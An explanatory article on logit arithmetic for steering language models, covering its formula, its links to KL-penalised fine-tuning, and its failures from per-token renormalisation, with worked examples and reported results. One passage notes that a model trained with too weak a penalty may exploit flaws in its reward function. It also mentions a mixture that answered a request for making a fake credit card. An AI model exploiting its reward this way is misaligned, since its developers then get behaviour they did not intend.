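# How Reliable Is Logit Arithmetic for Controlling Language Models?

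## What is logit arithmetic, and what would make it reliable?

Logit arithmetic is a method of steering a language model while it generates text. At every step the model produces a score, called a logit, for each word it could write next. The method changes these scores without changing the model itself. It adds the scores of a second model that shows more of some desired behaviour and subtracts the scores of a third that shows less of it. Researchers have used it to make models less toxic, transfer the effects of a small model's training to a large one, strengthen instructions, imitate a model that never saw certain data, and expose rare failures. Much of its appeal is that the large model doesn't need retraining and a single number sets the strength of the adjustment. It is harder to establish whether the adjustment has the intended effect and no others.

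### From context to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most tokens in English are whole words, though they tend to be smaller in German. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can produce.

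Given a context, meaning all the text so far, the network computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every token u.

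Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same constant to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the gaps between logits, and a gap of 1 makes one token e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely as another.

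A sampler then picks a token and appends it to the context, and the model runs again. Always picking the most likely token produces generic, repetitive text. Picking at random according to the probabilities produces strange sentences, because each odd token is rare but there are so many that one gets picked fairly often. Practical samplers therefore exclude unlikely tokens or lower their probabilities. With any sampler, each choice becomes part of the context for the next, so a small change in the probabilities at one step can lead to very different text afterwards.

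### The formula

Logit arithmetic runs three models on the same context. The target model is the one whose output someone wants to steer. The other two are auxiliary models: the expert, whose logits go in with a plus sign, and the anti-expert, whose logits go in with a minus sign. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, wrote the combination as

steered logits = target logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits).

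For every token in the vocabulary, the method subtracts one model's logit from another's to get the logit difference. It multiplies this difference by the weight α and adds the result to the target model's logit. Softmax then converts the adjusted logits into probabilities, the sampler chooses a token, and all three models add that token to their context for the next step.

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, set out the steps. A model's logit for a token equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant, which depends on the context but not on the token. Replace each logit in the formula by a log-probability plus its constant, and the constants of the three models collect into a single number, the same for every token. Softmax cancels it. Write P, P⁺ and P⁻ for the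 probabilities under the target, the expert and the anti-expert, and S for the steered probabilities:

log S(v) = log P(v) + α × (log P⁺(v) − log P⁻(v)) + constant

S(v) ∝ P(v) × (P⁺(v) / P⁻(v))^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each token by its total over all tokens gives probabilities that sum to one.

Suppose only three tokens can begin a reply: "thanks", "idiot" and "well". The table gives invented probabilities for the three models, the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, and the steered result at three weights.

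| Token | Target | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| idiot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| well | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

At α = 1, the products are 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Dividing each by their total, 1.36, gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.04 and 0.22. At α = 3, the ratios are cubed to 8, 0.008 and 3.375, and the probability of "idiot" drops from its original 0.3 to about 0.0005.

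Merchant and Levy describe a ratio above 1 as raising a token's probability and a ratio below 1 as lowering it, which is true before the division by the total but not always after it. In the row for "well", the ratio is 1.5, but the probability rises only slightly at α = 1, then falls, and at α = 3 it is lower than it was without steering. This happens because "thanks" has a higher ratio and takes a growing share of the total. As α increases further, the probability of the token with the highest ratio approaches 1.

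This causes problems when the token with the highest ratio is not a sensible one. For example, a fourth token, some stray fragment, might have a probability of 0.0001 under the target, 0.001 under the expert and 0.00001 under the anti-expert. All three models make it very unlikely, but its ratio is 100. Its steered probability is under 1% at α = 1, about 29% at α = 2 and about 96% at α = 3. Liu and colleagues guard against this with a plausibility cut-off. Before adding the logit difference, they keep only the target's most probable tokens and set the logits of all others to minus infinity, which gives those tokens zero probability whatever their ratio.

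At α = 0, the formula leaves the target unchanged, and a negative α steers it in the opposite direction from a positive one. If the target also serves as the anti-expert, its probabilities cancel at α = 1, leaving exactly the expert. In that case, values between 0 and 1 blend the target and the expert, and values above 1 go past the expert to a model that nobody has trained.

### Where the logit difference comes from

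The auxiliary models don't need to write well, because the subtraction cancels whatever they have in common. Merchant and Levy got useful results even from trigram models, which predict a token by counting which tokens have followed the previous two. The hard part is choosing two models that differ in the desired way and in little else.

One way is to fine-tune two copies of a small model on contrasting text. For their work on toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. The expert was partly meant to imitate online comments too, because without it the difference would have reflected many general features of online comments as well as toxicity.

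Another pair is the same model after and before post-training, the training that follows a model's first general training on text. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) takes the differences between such pairs for models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It adds several of these differences together to predict how training on a new reward would change a model.

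The two sets of logits can also come from one model under two prompts, which is known as guidance. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a one-sentence fairy tale. With a prompt suited to children, the model wrote about a brave princess who outwitted a grumpy dragon. Subtracting 0.6 times the logits of the same task under an adult persona produced a tale with a unicorn that pooped ice cream, which is closer to what a child might write. Prompting alone doesn't let the user set the strength of an effect with a number. It can also backfire when the aim is to avoid something. For example, an instruction not to mention cats may make the model more likely to mention them.

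Finally, the two models in the pair can differ in their training data. Merchant and Levy wanted to test a model's financial forecasts on past years, but its training data already included how those years turned out. They fine-tuned a small expert model on the knowledge to keep and a small anti-expert on the knowledge to forget.

In each case the models must share a vocabulary, because the method subtracts one model's logit for a token from another model's logit for the same token. Producing each token also takes more computation. Merchant and Levy estimate that it rises from 2N operations to 2(N + 2n), where N is the number of parameters in the target model and n is the number in each auxiliary model. That is about 30% more for the models in their financial experiments, which had a target of 27 billion parameters and two auxiliary models of 4 billion each.

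### From products of experts to DExperts

Combining models by multiplication is older than large language models. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) proposed multiplying the probability distributions of several models, which it called "experts", and renormalising the result. Unlike a mixture, which averages the distributions, a product can be sharper than the models that go into it, because any one expert can rule out a possibility by giving it a very low probability. For sentences, Hinton imagined one expert for tense agreement and another for number agreement between subject and verb, so that only a sentence with both kinds of agreement keeps a high probability. The factors in the product must be positive but need not be probabilities, so one of them can be a ratio such as P⁺/P⁻.

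But sampling from a product is hard, as Hinton pointed out. Renormalising means summing over every possible outcome, which for text means every possible text. Logit arithmetic avoids this by multiplying probabilities at each token, so the sum runs only over the vocabulary. However, as Hamidieh and colleagues note, the resulting texts do not in general follow the distribution that multiplying over whole texts would give.

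By 2020 several groups were trying to steer GPT-2-era models without retraining them. PPLM used a classifier to alter a model's hidden states, but it was very slow. GeDi and FUDGE used Bayes' rule to reweight each candidate next token by the probability that the text would have the wanted attribute. GeDi estimated that probability with a small language model, and FUDGE used a trained classifier. DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, dropped the attribute estimate and combined the language models' own distributions directly in a product. Two years later Dekoninck and colleagues showed that DExperts and several prompt-based methods were all weighted sums of log-probabilities, with positive weights for what to add and negative weights for what to avoid.

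### Five tests of reliability

At a single step, the arithmetic is exact. Three distributions and a weight determine the fourth, and anyone can check the result by hand. But users care about the finished text, which is hundreds of tokens long, and the formula doesn't guarantee how that will turn out. A reliable method of control would pass these tests.

1. The intended behaviour changes. The evidence has to come from finished text. Liu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. Such detectors overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority group, so they asked human raters as well. A claim that steering works is only as good as the measure behind it.

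2. More weight gives predictably more change. In the example above, each extra unit of α multiplies the odds of "thanks" against "idiot" by exactly ten. Nothing so tidy holds for a whole text. Dekoninck and colleagues object that exponents of this kind enter the formula ad hoc and soon lose any reading in terms of probability. There may also be a best strength, with worse results beyond it. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, used a simpler relative of logit arithmetic that adds a fixed bonus to the logits of selected tokens. Their success in hitting a given reading level peaked at a bonus of 1.5 and then fell.

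3. The text stays coherent. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a larger model finds the text improbable. Perplexity alone can flatter a text that repeats itself, so Liu and colleagues also counted how many different words and short phrases appeared, and asked raters whether each continuation was fluent and followed from its prompt.

4. Little else changes. This is probably the hardest test to run, because the list of other behaviours has no end. Off-target effects can start from something as trivial as layout. Merchant and Levy describe a model that is writing a numbered list of stocks. If one small model gives high probability to a ticker symbol after "1." and the other does not, their logits no longer cancel, and the difference contains formatting as well as knowledge. A good score on the intended behaviour can hide such changes. In one set of experiments by Hamidieh and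 colleagues, with experts trained on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, the combination came close to the reward of a really trained model. Yet in only 13 of 32 cases was its distribution closer to that model's than the untrained starting model's was. They had not tested whether their method predicts unintended effects such as rare failures.

5. The effect holds on new inputs and beside other controls. Liu and colleagues trained auxiliary models for positive and negative tone on film reviews and then tried them on prompts from ordinary web pages, including prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. As for other controls, a second logit difference simply joins the sum with a weight of its own. The sum always exists, but the effects need not add up. Hamidieh and colleagues found that differences with little in common partly cancelled when they averaged them, so that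 the combination moved less far than a model trained on the combined reward, and they had to scale it up to compensate.

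## When does the combination match a model that could have been trained?

With a large enough weight, logit arithmetic produces a distribution that no existing model has. The main argument for trusting it anyway starts from a mathematical description of fine-tuning and concludes that, under certain conditions, further training would have produced the same distribution.

### Fine-tuning as a reward with a penalty

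Suppose a developer has a reference model and a reward function r, which gives a score to every possible reply y to a prompt. Training on the reward alone would push the model towards whichever reply scores highest, however strange that reply might be. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. If a candidate model gives reply y the probability Q(y) and the reference model gives it P_ref(y), then

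KL(Q ‖ P_ref) = Σ Q(y) log(Q(y) / P_ref(y))

and the aim of training is to maximise

J(Q) = Σ Q(y) r(y) − β KL(Q ‖ P_ref),

where both sums run over all possible replies. This problem has an exact solution:

P*(y) = P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) puts it into a single identity. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(P*(y)/P_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in J makes P_ref cancel, leaving

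J(Q) = β log Z − β KL(Q ‖ P*).

The first term doesn't depend on Q. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J is highest only when Q equals P*.

For example, suppose a model can give only two replies, a curt one with probability 80% and a polite one with probability 20%. The reward is 0 for the curt reply and 1 for the polite one. The best trade-off gives the polite reply a probability of 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5, and 93% at β = 0.25.

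The rearranged formula also lets anyone with both models recover the reward, up to a scale and a constant. The log-ratio of the tuned model to the reference model, log(P*(y)/P_ref(y)), equals r(y)/β minus log Z, and log Z is the same for every reply to the prompt. Logit arithmetic adds a log-ratio of this kind to the target.

### Borrowing the reward from a small model

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used this to estimate what a large model would have become if someone had fine-tuned it. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, takes the log-ratio from a small tuned model and its small reference model, then swaps in a large reference model:

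S(y) ∝ P_large(y) × P_small-tuned(y) / P_small(y).

Suppose the small model was tuned to the exact optimum for a reward r with KL penalty β. The ratio of its tuned to untuned probability for a reply y is then exp(r(y)/β) times a constant. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by this ratio and renormalizing gives the large model's exact optimum for the same reward and penalty. This is logit arithmetic at α = 1, applied to whole replies. Any other positive α gives the optimum for a penalty of β/α.

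Mitchell and colleagues use the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his birth year as well as to two possible cities. Fine-tuning teaches the small model to answer with a place, but not which place is right. The ratio between the two small models lowers the probability of the year and leaves the choice of city to the large base model, which gives the correct one. This only works if the two small models split probability between the cities in about the same way, so that the ratio favors neither city.

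Many fine-tuned models learned to imitate examples and never had a reward function. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the derivation covers them too. For any tuned model and its reference, one can define the reward as β times their log-ratio, which makes the tuned model the optimum for that reward. *From r to Q* (2024) similarly concludes that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward.

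*Logit Grafting*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that adding a small pair's logit difference to a larger model gives the unique optimum of a reward with a KL penalty. This makes α interpretable as the trade-off between the reward and staying close to the larger model. But the result is true by construction, so it can't show that the reward is a good one. It would also hold for a badly chosen pair whose difference mostly concerned formatting.

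### Changing the penalty after training

Developers usually find a good β by training several models at different penalties, which is expensive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to imitate the others with just one. At a penalty of β/λ, the optimum is proportional to P_ref(y) exp(λr(y)/β). The exponential is exp(r(y)/β) raised to the power λ, and the tuned model's ratio to the reference supplies exp(r(y)/β) up to a constant. Therefore

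P_(β/λ)(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × (P_tuned(y) / P_ref(y))^λ = P_ref(y)^(1−λ) × P_tuned(y)^λ.

Applied to one token at a time, this becomes

mixed logits = λ × tuned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits.

This mixing is logit arithmetic with the reference model as both target and anti-expert, the tuned model as expert, and α = λ. In the example above, mixing at λ = 2 raises the β = 0.5 model's share of courteous replies from 65% to 93%, exactly as training at β = 0.25 would. Values of λ above 1 therefore correspond to training with a weaker penalty.

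Liu, Guo and colleagues checked this by comparing the mixtures with models they trained at other penalties. They first used a deliberately crude reward, under which T5-small, which they had trained to summarise news, lost a point for any summary outside a fixed range of lengths. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths.

A harder test used Reddit posts, the larger model T5-Large and a reward learned from human preferences. It started with a model trained at β = 0.1 and varied λ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, another language model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates against the reference model, even at λ = 2, 5 and 10. Results from the mixtures also correctly showed that a penalty weaker than 0.1 would give better summaries.

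The mixtures matched the retrained models less well on another measure of the same task. The team took pairs of summaries that people had ranked and counted how often each model gave the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. The mixtures scored much like the retrained models at small λ, but the gap grew with λ, and the team concluded that the mixture "fails to be a good approximator" when λ is above 1. This is compatible with the win rates, because two models can write equally good summaries while assigning quite different probabilities to the same text. The win rates may be enough for choosing a penalty, but they are weak evidence that the mixture would behave like the retrained model in other respects.

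The team used mixtures to choose a penalty for retraining the chat model Zephyr-7B. On MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions that GPT-4 scores out of ten, λ = 0.5 did nearly as well as λ = 1. The team then retrained the model at the corresponding penalty, twice the original one, and it scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original model.

At high λ the text became garbled. When a user asked how to make a fake credit card, the Zephyr mixture gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still gave a warning, but with words run together. In another experiment, a version of PaLM 2 had learned to restate arguments without adding any of its own. At λ = 5 the mixture copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. Training with a very weak penalty can also ruin a model, because the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward function. Liu, Guo and colleagues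 attribute the copying to such exploitation. But they didn't compare these outputs with models trained at such weak penalties, so the garbling could equally come from the mixing.

The mixture is likely to match a trained model less closely when λ is above 1, because it amplifies training errors. If training fell slightly short, the tuned model's log-ratio is r(y)/β plus some error. The mixture multiplies the whole log-ratio by λ, which halves the error at λ = 0.5 and makes it ten times as large at λ = 10. A model trained at β/10 would have errors of its own, but they wouldn't necessarily be ten times those of the first model.

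Results from image generators fit this pattern. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) trained the image model SDXL at six penalties from 500 to 10,000 and mixed models at each step of image generation. Mixtures that started from the model with a penalty of 2,000 and used λ below 1 came within about 0.3% of the retrained models' average scores on three automatic measures. The match is less close than that figure suggests, because the models' own scores barely differed. On PickScore, a measure that predicts human preferences, the four models with penalties of 2,000 or more scored between 0.2308 and 0.2313.

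The cases with λ above 1 are more informative. At λ = 2 the mixture scored 0.2296, below the starting model's 0.2313, which suggested that halving the penalty would make the images worse. But the model trained at that penalty scored 0.2314, no worse than the starting model. At λ = 4 the retrained model's score did fall, to 0.2273, but the mixture's fell further, to 0.2243.

### Flexible realignment

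Mixing two models of the same size doubles the computation needed to generate text. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, proposed two ways to avoid this. One is to train a single model to reproduce the mixture's next-token probabilities. They did this using a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the reference and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a version that further reinforcement learning had made more accurate and less wordy, as the tuned model. The table gives results on two sets of mathematics problems and the average reduction in tokens across those two sets and a third.

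| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0% | 80.2% | – |
| λ = 0.5 | 38.3% | 83.7% | 17% |
| Tuned (DeepScaleR) | 37.5% | 85.2% | 34% |
| λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 37% |
| λ = 2 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 42% |
| λ = 5 | 31.3% | 84.0% | 48% |
| λ = 10 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 51% |

The answers kept getting shorter as λ rose, but accuracy peaked at around 1.5 and then declined. The peak is slight, as λ = 1.5 gave nine more correct answers out of 240 on AIME than the tuned model. Still, length and accuracy clearly respond differently to λ, although the same training changed both.

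The other method adds one trainable layer at the bottom of a model. The model processes each input both with and without the new layer and mixes the two sets of logits, so users can still change λ after training. Zhu and colleagues trained such a layer for Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built from AI feedback. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the model's MT-Bench score from 8.17 to 8.51 on the first turn of a conversation but lowered it from 7.53 to 5.58 on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations.

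Their results also provide an unplanned check on the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. At β = 0.01, the model had a win rate of 45.5% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Mixing this model with its reference at λ = 2 should imitate training at β = 0.005, and the mixture reached 58.0%. But a model they trained at β = 0.005, with the same learning rate, reached only 46.7%. The mixture performed better than the retrained model, so it was not a good imitation of it.

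The likely explanation is that β had little effect on how far the trained model moved. Halving β changed the win rate by about one point, while raising the learning rate tenfold at β = 0.01 cut the win rate to 31.0%. The learning rate would make no difference if training reached a true optimum.

### The proportionality condition

Often a developer has no reward function in mind, only a model that would be good to have. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, studied the case where that ideal is a retrained model, meaning one trained from scratch without certain data. They gave a condition under which logit arithmetic recovers it exactly, and the condition applies to any ideal. For each token v in a given context, write

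D(v) = log P_ideal(v) − log P(v), the change that the target needs, and

d(v) = log P⁺(v) − log P⁻(v), the change that the auxiliary models supply.

Suppose d(v) = m × D(v) for every token v, where m is a positive constant. Then adding α × d(v) to log P(v) gives log P(v) + αm × D(v), which equals log P_ideal(v) when α = 1/m. So the small models' changes can be too large or too small, as long as they are off by the same factor for every token.

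Perfect fine-tuning would satisfy the condition for whole replies. If a small and a large model both reach the optimum for the same reward r, with penalties β_small and β_large, their log-ratios are r/β_small and r/β_large apart from constants, so m = β_large/β_small for every prompt.

Real models won't match this exactly, so Suriyakumar and colleagues consider a looser condition in which d(v)/D(v) lies between two positive numbers, c1 and c2. They recommend an α between 1/c2 and 1/c1 and describe the result as approximately right. The possible error depends on how far apart c1 and c2 are. With c1 = 0.5, c2 = 2 and α = 1, each token gets between half and double the correct change on a log scale. If the ideal model would make a token about 55 times less likely before renormalising, the combination might make it anywhere from about 7 to about 3,000 times less likely. The bounds also cover only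 tokens that the target makes at least as likely as the ideal model does, so they don't constrain tokens that should become more likely.

Errors can also accumulate over a long text. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows that, for a closely related method, if the error in the logits has size at most ε at each step, the KL divergence from the ideal over T tokens is at most Tε²/4, so the guarantee weakens as the text gets longer.

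Even if m is the same for all tokens in one context, as the condition requires, it can differ in other contexts. Suppose the only two candidates for the next token are a name that the model should forget and a neutral word. The target gives the name a probability of 90%, and the retrained model gives it 10%. If m = 1, then α = 1 matches the retrained model. In a context with the same probabilities but m = 0.5, α = 1 makes only half the necessary correction to the logits, and the name still has a probability of 50%. Raising α to 2 fixes that context but overcorrects the first one, where the probability of the name falls to about 0.1% instead of 10%.

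Such variation is plausible because fine-tuning may change a small model a lot on one topic and very little on another. Where fine-tuning changes nothing, d(v) is zero and no value of α helps. Choosing α by its average score on a benchmark gives a single compromise across contexts. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried four values and found that the best was 0.5 or 1, depending on the task. They present the condition as an intuition for why their method works and acknowledge that they have no rigorous guarantees beyond it.

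### From the proofs to real models

Applying these proofs to a real training run requires three assumptions. The first is that fine-tuning reached the optimum. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses PPO, an algorithm that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as only an approximate optimiser of the penalised reward. Fine-tuning may also be unable to reach the optimum. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyses cases where no setting of the model's parameters can represent it.

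*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that the relation DPO assumes between reward and optimal model takes a different form when the model can't represent every distribution. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), DPO can also optimise a different objective from the penalised reward, and this doesn't show in the training loss. Mitchell and colleagues avoid the assumption by defining the reward as whatever log-ratio training produces. But then the combination maximises the reward that training instilled, including its mistakes, which may not be the reward the developer chose.

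Emulated fine-tuning also assumes that the small pair's reward suits the large model. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *Cross-model Control*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on the same instructions and compared the changes in log-probabilities. The changes looked very similar, though the paper's heat maps come from a single question about the northern lights.

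The similarity between the combination and a trained model has limits. Wu and colleagues took the logit difference between the fine-tuned and base versions of a 110-million-parameter model and added it to larger Llama-2 base models. This raised the 7B model's win rate on an instruction-following test from 4.2% to 8.5%, but lowered the 70B model's from 11.6% to 8.6%. They also trained a network of the same size specifically to correct the logits of Llama-2-7B, and it raised the 70B model's win rate to 49.8%. A tiny model can therefore improve a much larger one, but the change that ordinary fine-tuning makes to a tiny model won't necessarily do so.

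Finally, the derivations of emulated fine-tuning and decoding-time realignment concern whole replies, but in practice both methods combine probabilities one token at a time. For a single context, the token-by-token version has a proof of its own: *Lightning Weave* (2026) shows that the combined distribution is the unique optimum of a local objective. That doesn't make the finished text optimal. *TreeBoN* (2024) gives the formula for a perfectly tuned model:

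β log(P*(token) / P_ref(token)) = V(context with the token) − V(context without it).

The soft value V measures how much reward the reference model's possible continuations offer from that point on. V depends on both β and the reference model, so changing the penalty or swapping in a larger model changes it. The original log-ratio, even multiplied by λ, will therefore generally not be correct for the new model.

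## Why can a combination that is right for each token be wrong for the whole text?

Renormalising after each token is the only reason that token-by-token sampling gives a different distribution from the one derived for whole replies. The difference remains even if every model is perfect and the arithmetic is exact.

### One division or many

Write w(v) for P(v) × (P⁺(v) / P⁻(v))^α, the weight of token v before renormalising. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the intended weight of a text, W, is the product of the w's along it. The whole-text version divides W by Z, the total weight of all possible texts:

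whole-text probability = W / Z.

No sampler can compute Z, so at each step it divides instead by n, the sum of w(v) over the vocabulary in the current context. A text of T tokens therefore ends up with

token-by-token probability = W / (n₁ × n₂ × … × n_T).

Z is the same for every text, but the normalisers (the n's) vary because different texts pass through different contexts. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) set out the token-level formula for an earlier generation of neural networks, so the issue is older than logit arithmetic.

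The token-by-token version gives too much probability to texts with small normalisers and too little to texts with large ones. When the combination is a plain product of two models, the normaliser is large where they agree about the next token and small where they disagree. Renormalising scales the total to one in both cases, so disagreement no longer lowers a text's probability. The error compounds with length. If one text's normalisers are on average 1% larger than another's, the relative probability of the two texts is off by a factor of about 145 after 500 tokens.

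### A two-token example

Suppose two models write two-token texts, and we multiply their probabilities to find texts that are likely under both. The first token is G or S, and both models give G a probability of 0.6 and S a probability of 0.4. The second token is x or y. After S, both models give x a probability of 0.9. After G, one model gives x a probability of 0.9 and the other gives y a probability of 0.9.

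For the first token, the products are 0.36 for G and 0.16 for S. They add up to 0.52, so the token-by-token version picks G 69% of the time. This calculation doesn't include the disagreement that follows G.

| Text | First model | Second model | Product | Whole text | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G x | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.0324 | 17% | 35% |
| G y | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.0324 | 17% | 35% |
| S x | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.1296 | 66% | 30% |
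| S y | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 1% | 0.4% |

Over whole texts, G's share is only 33%. The best text by far is "S x", to which both models give high probability, but the token-by-token version produces each of the G texts more often than "S x". The normaliser for the second token is 0.18 after G and 0.82 after S, and the token-by-token version divides by it, which removes this difference.

### Low temperature and power sampling

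The same thing happens with a single model. Lowering the temperature of a sampler multiplies every logit by a number k above 1, which raises each token's probability to the power k before renormalising. In logit arithmetic, this means the target model also serves as the expert, the anti-expert gives every token the same probability, and α is k − 1. The finished texts do not generally follow the power distribution, in which each whole text's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to the power k.

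*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that sampling each token at low temperature is not equivalent to sampling whole texts from the power distribution. A token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that continue from it. Low-temperature sampling raises this sum to the power k, whereas the power distribution raises each text's probability to the power k before adding. In the paper's example, there are three possible texts, "ab" with weight 0.40 and "ba" and "bb" with 0.25 each (only the ratios matter, so the weights need not add up to 1). With k = 2, the power distribution gives starting with "a" a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and starting with "b" a weight of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so "a" is more likely. Low temperature also gives "a" 0.16, but gives "b" (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25, so "b" is more likely. Low-temperature sampling can therefore favour an opening with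 many mediocre continuations over one with a single good continuation.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derived the exact factor that low-temperature sampling leaves out. At each step, multiplying each token's low-temperature probability by this factor and renormalising gives the power distribution. A token's factor is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations after it, each raised to the power k. At the last token, no continuation remains, so the two distributions are the same.

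The difference affects accuracy. Karan and Du sampled approximately from the power distribution with k = 4 by repeatedly choosing a random position in a text, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability. This took about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) later targeted the same distribution with a faster method, which took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. The accuracies on these problems were as follows.

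| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 76.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6% | 74.0% | 77.8% |

For the first three models, the token-by-token version captured between 60% and 73% of the improvement with almost no extra computation. For Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to reason at length, it captured about a tenth. On HumanEval's programming problems, it cut that model's accuracy from 46.8% to 40.8%, whereas the whole-text version raised it to 50.6%. The faster method generates 64 candidates for each answer, so some of its advantage could come from having more attempts. But picking the most probable of 64 ordinary samples gave Qwen2.5-7B only 67.0% on MATH-500, so the extra attempts don't explain all of it.

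### The physicist and the author

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the same drift in ordinary language. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two next-token distributions to try to get names of people who are both physicists and authors.

The team generated 200 completions by searching for those that scored well token by token, then scored each in two ways. The token-level score was the product of renormalised next-token probabilities. The whole-text score multiplied the two prompts' probabilities for the entire completion and normalised once, over the 200 completions. Token-level scoring gave relatively too much probability to completions such as "a great guy" and too little to ones such as "Carl Sagan". The word "a", like G in the two-token example, is likely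 after either prompt, so it scores well in the first step. Most of its continuations are individually improbable, but this doesn't count against it until later, when the sampler has already chosen it.

As a check, the team scored the same completions under a single prompt that states the aim directly, "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-text scores and 0.090 with the token-level scores. The second correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

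The gap is strikingly large, but it comes from one pair of prompts on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The correlation may also be high partly because GPT-2 assigns high probability to some completions after almost any prompt of this kind. The experiment shows that token-level scores can lose nearly all connection with the intended meaning, but not how often this happens.

### Many drafts instead of one

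Sequential Monte Carlo is a standard statistical method for sampling from distributions whose normalizing constant can't be computed. Chan and colleagues applied it to combinations of language models.

1. Start many partial texts, called particles, from the same prompt.
2. Extend each by one token, using the ordinary token-by-token combination.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the normaliser n that this step has just divided out.
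4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, resample: copy the heavy ones, drop the light ones and make the weights equal again.
5. At the end, draw one finished text with a probability proportional to its weight.

In the two-token example, about 692 of 1,000 particles would begin with G and 308 with S. The second token multiplies the weight of each G particle by 0.18 and each S particle by 0.82. The total weight is then about 125 for G and 253 for S, which gives G its correct share of 33%. The result is approximate with few particles, but it approaches the whole-text distribution as their number grows.

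Token-by-token sampling is therefore a sensible starting point. For the power distribution, Azizi and colleagues proved that, among ways of choosing the next token without looking ahead, sampling at low temperature makes the importance weights vary least at each step. The weights still vary between texts, depending on how uncertain the model was at each token.

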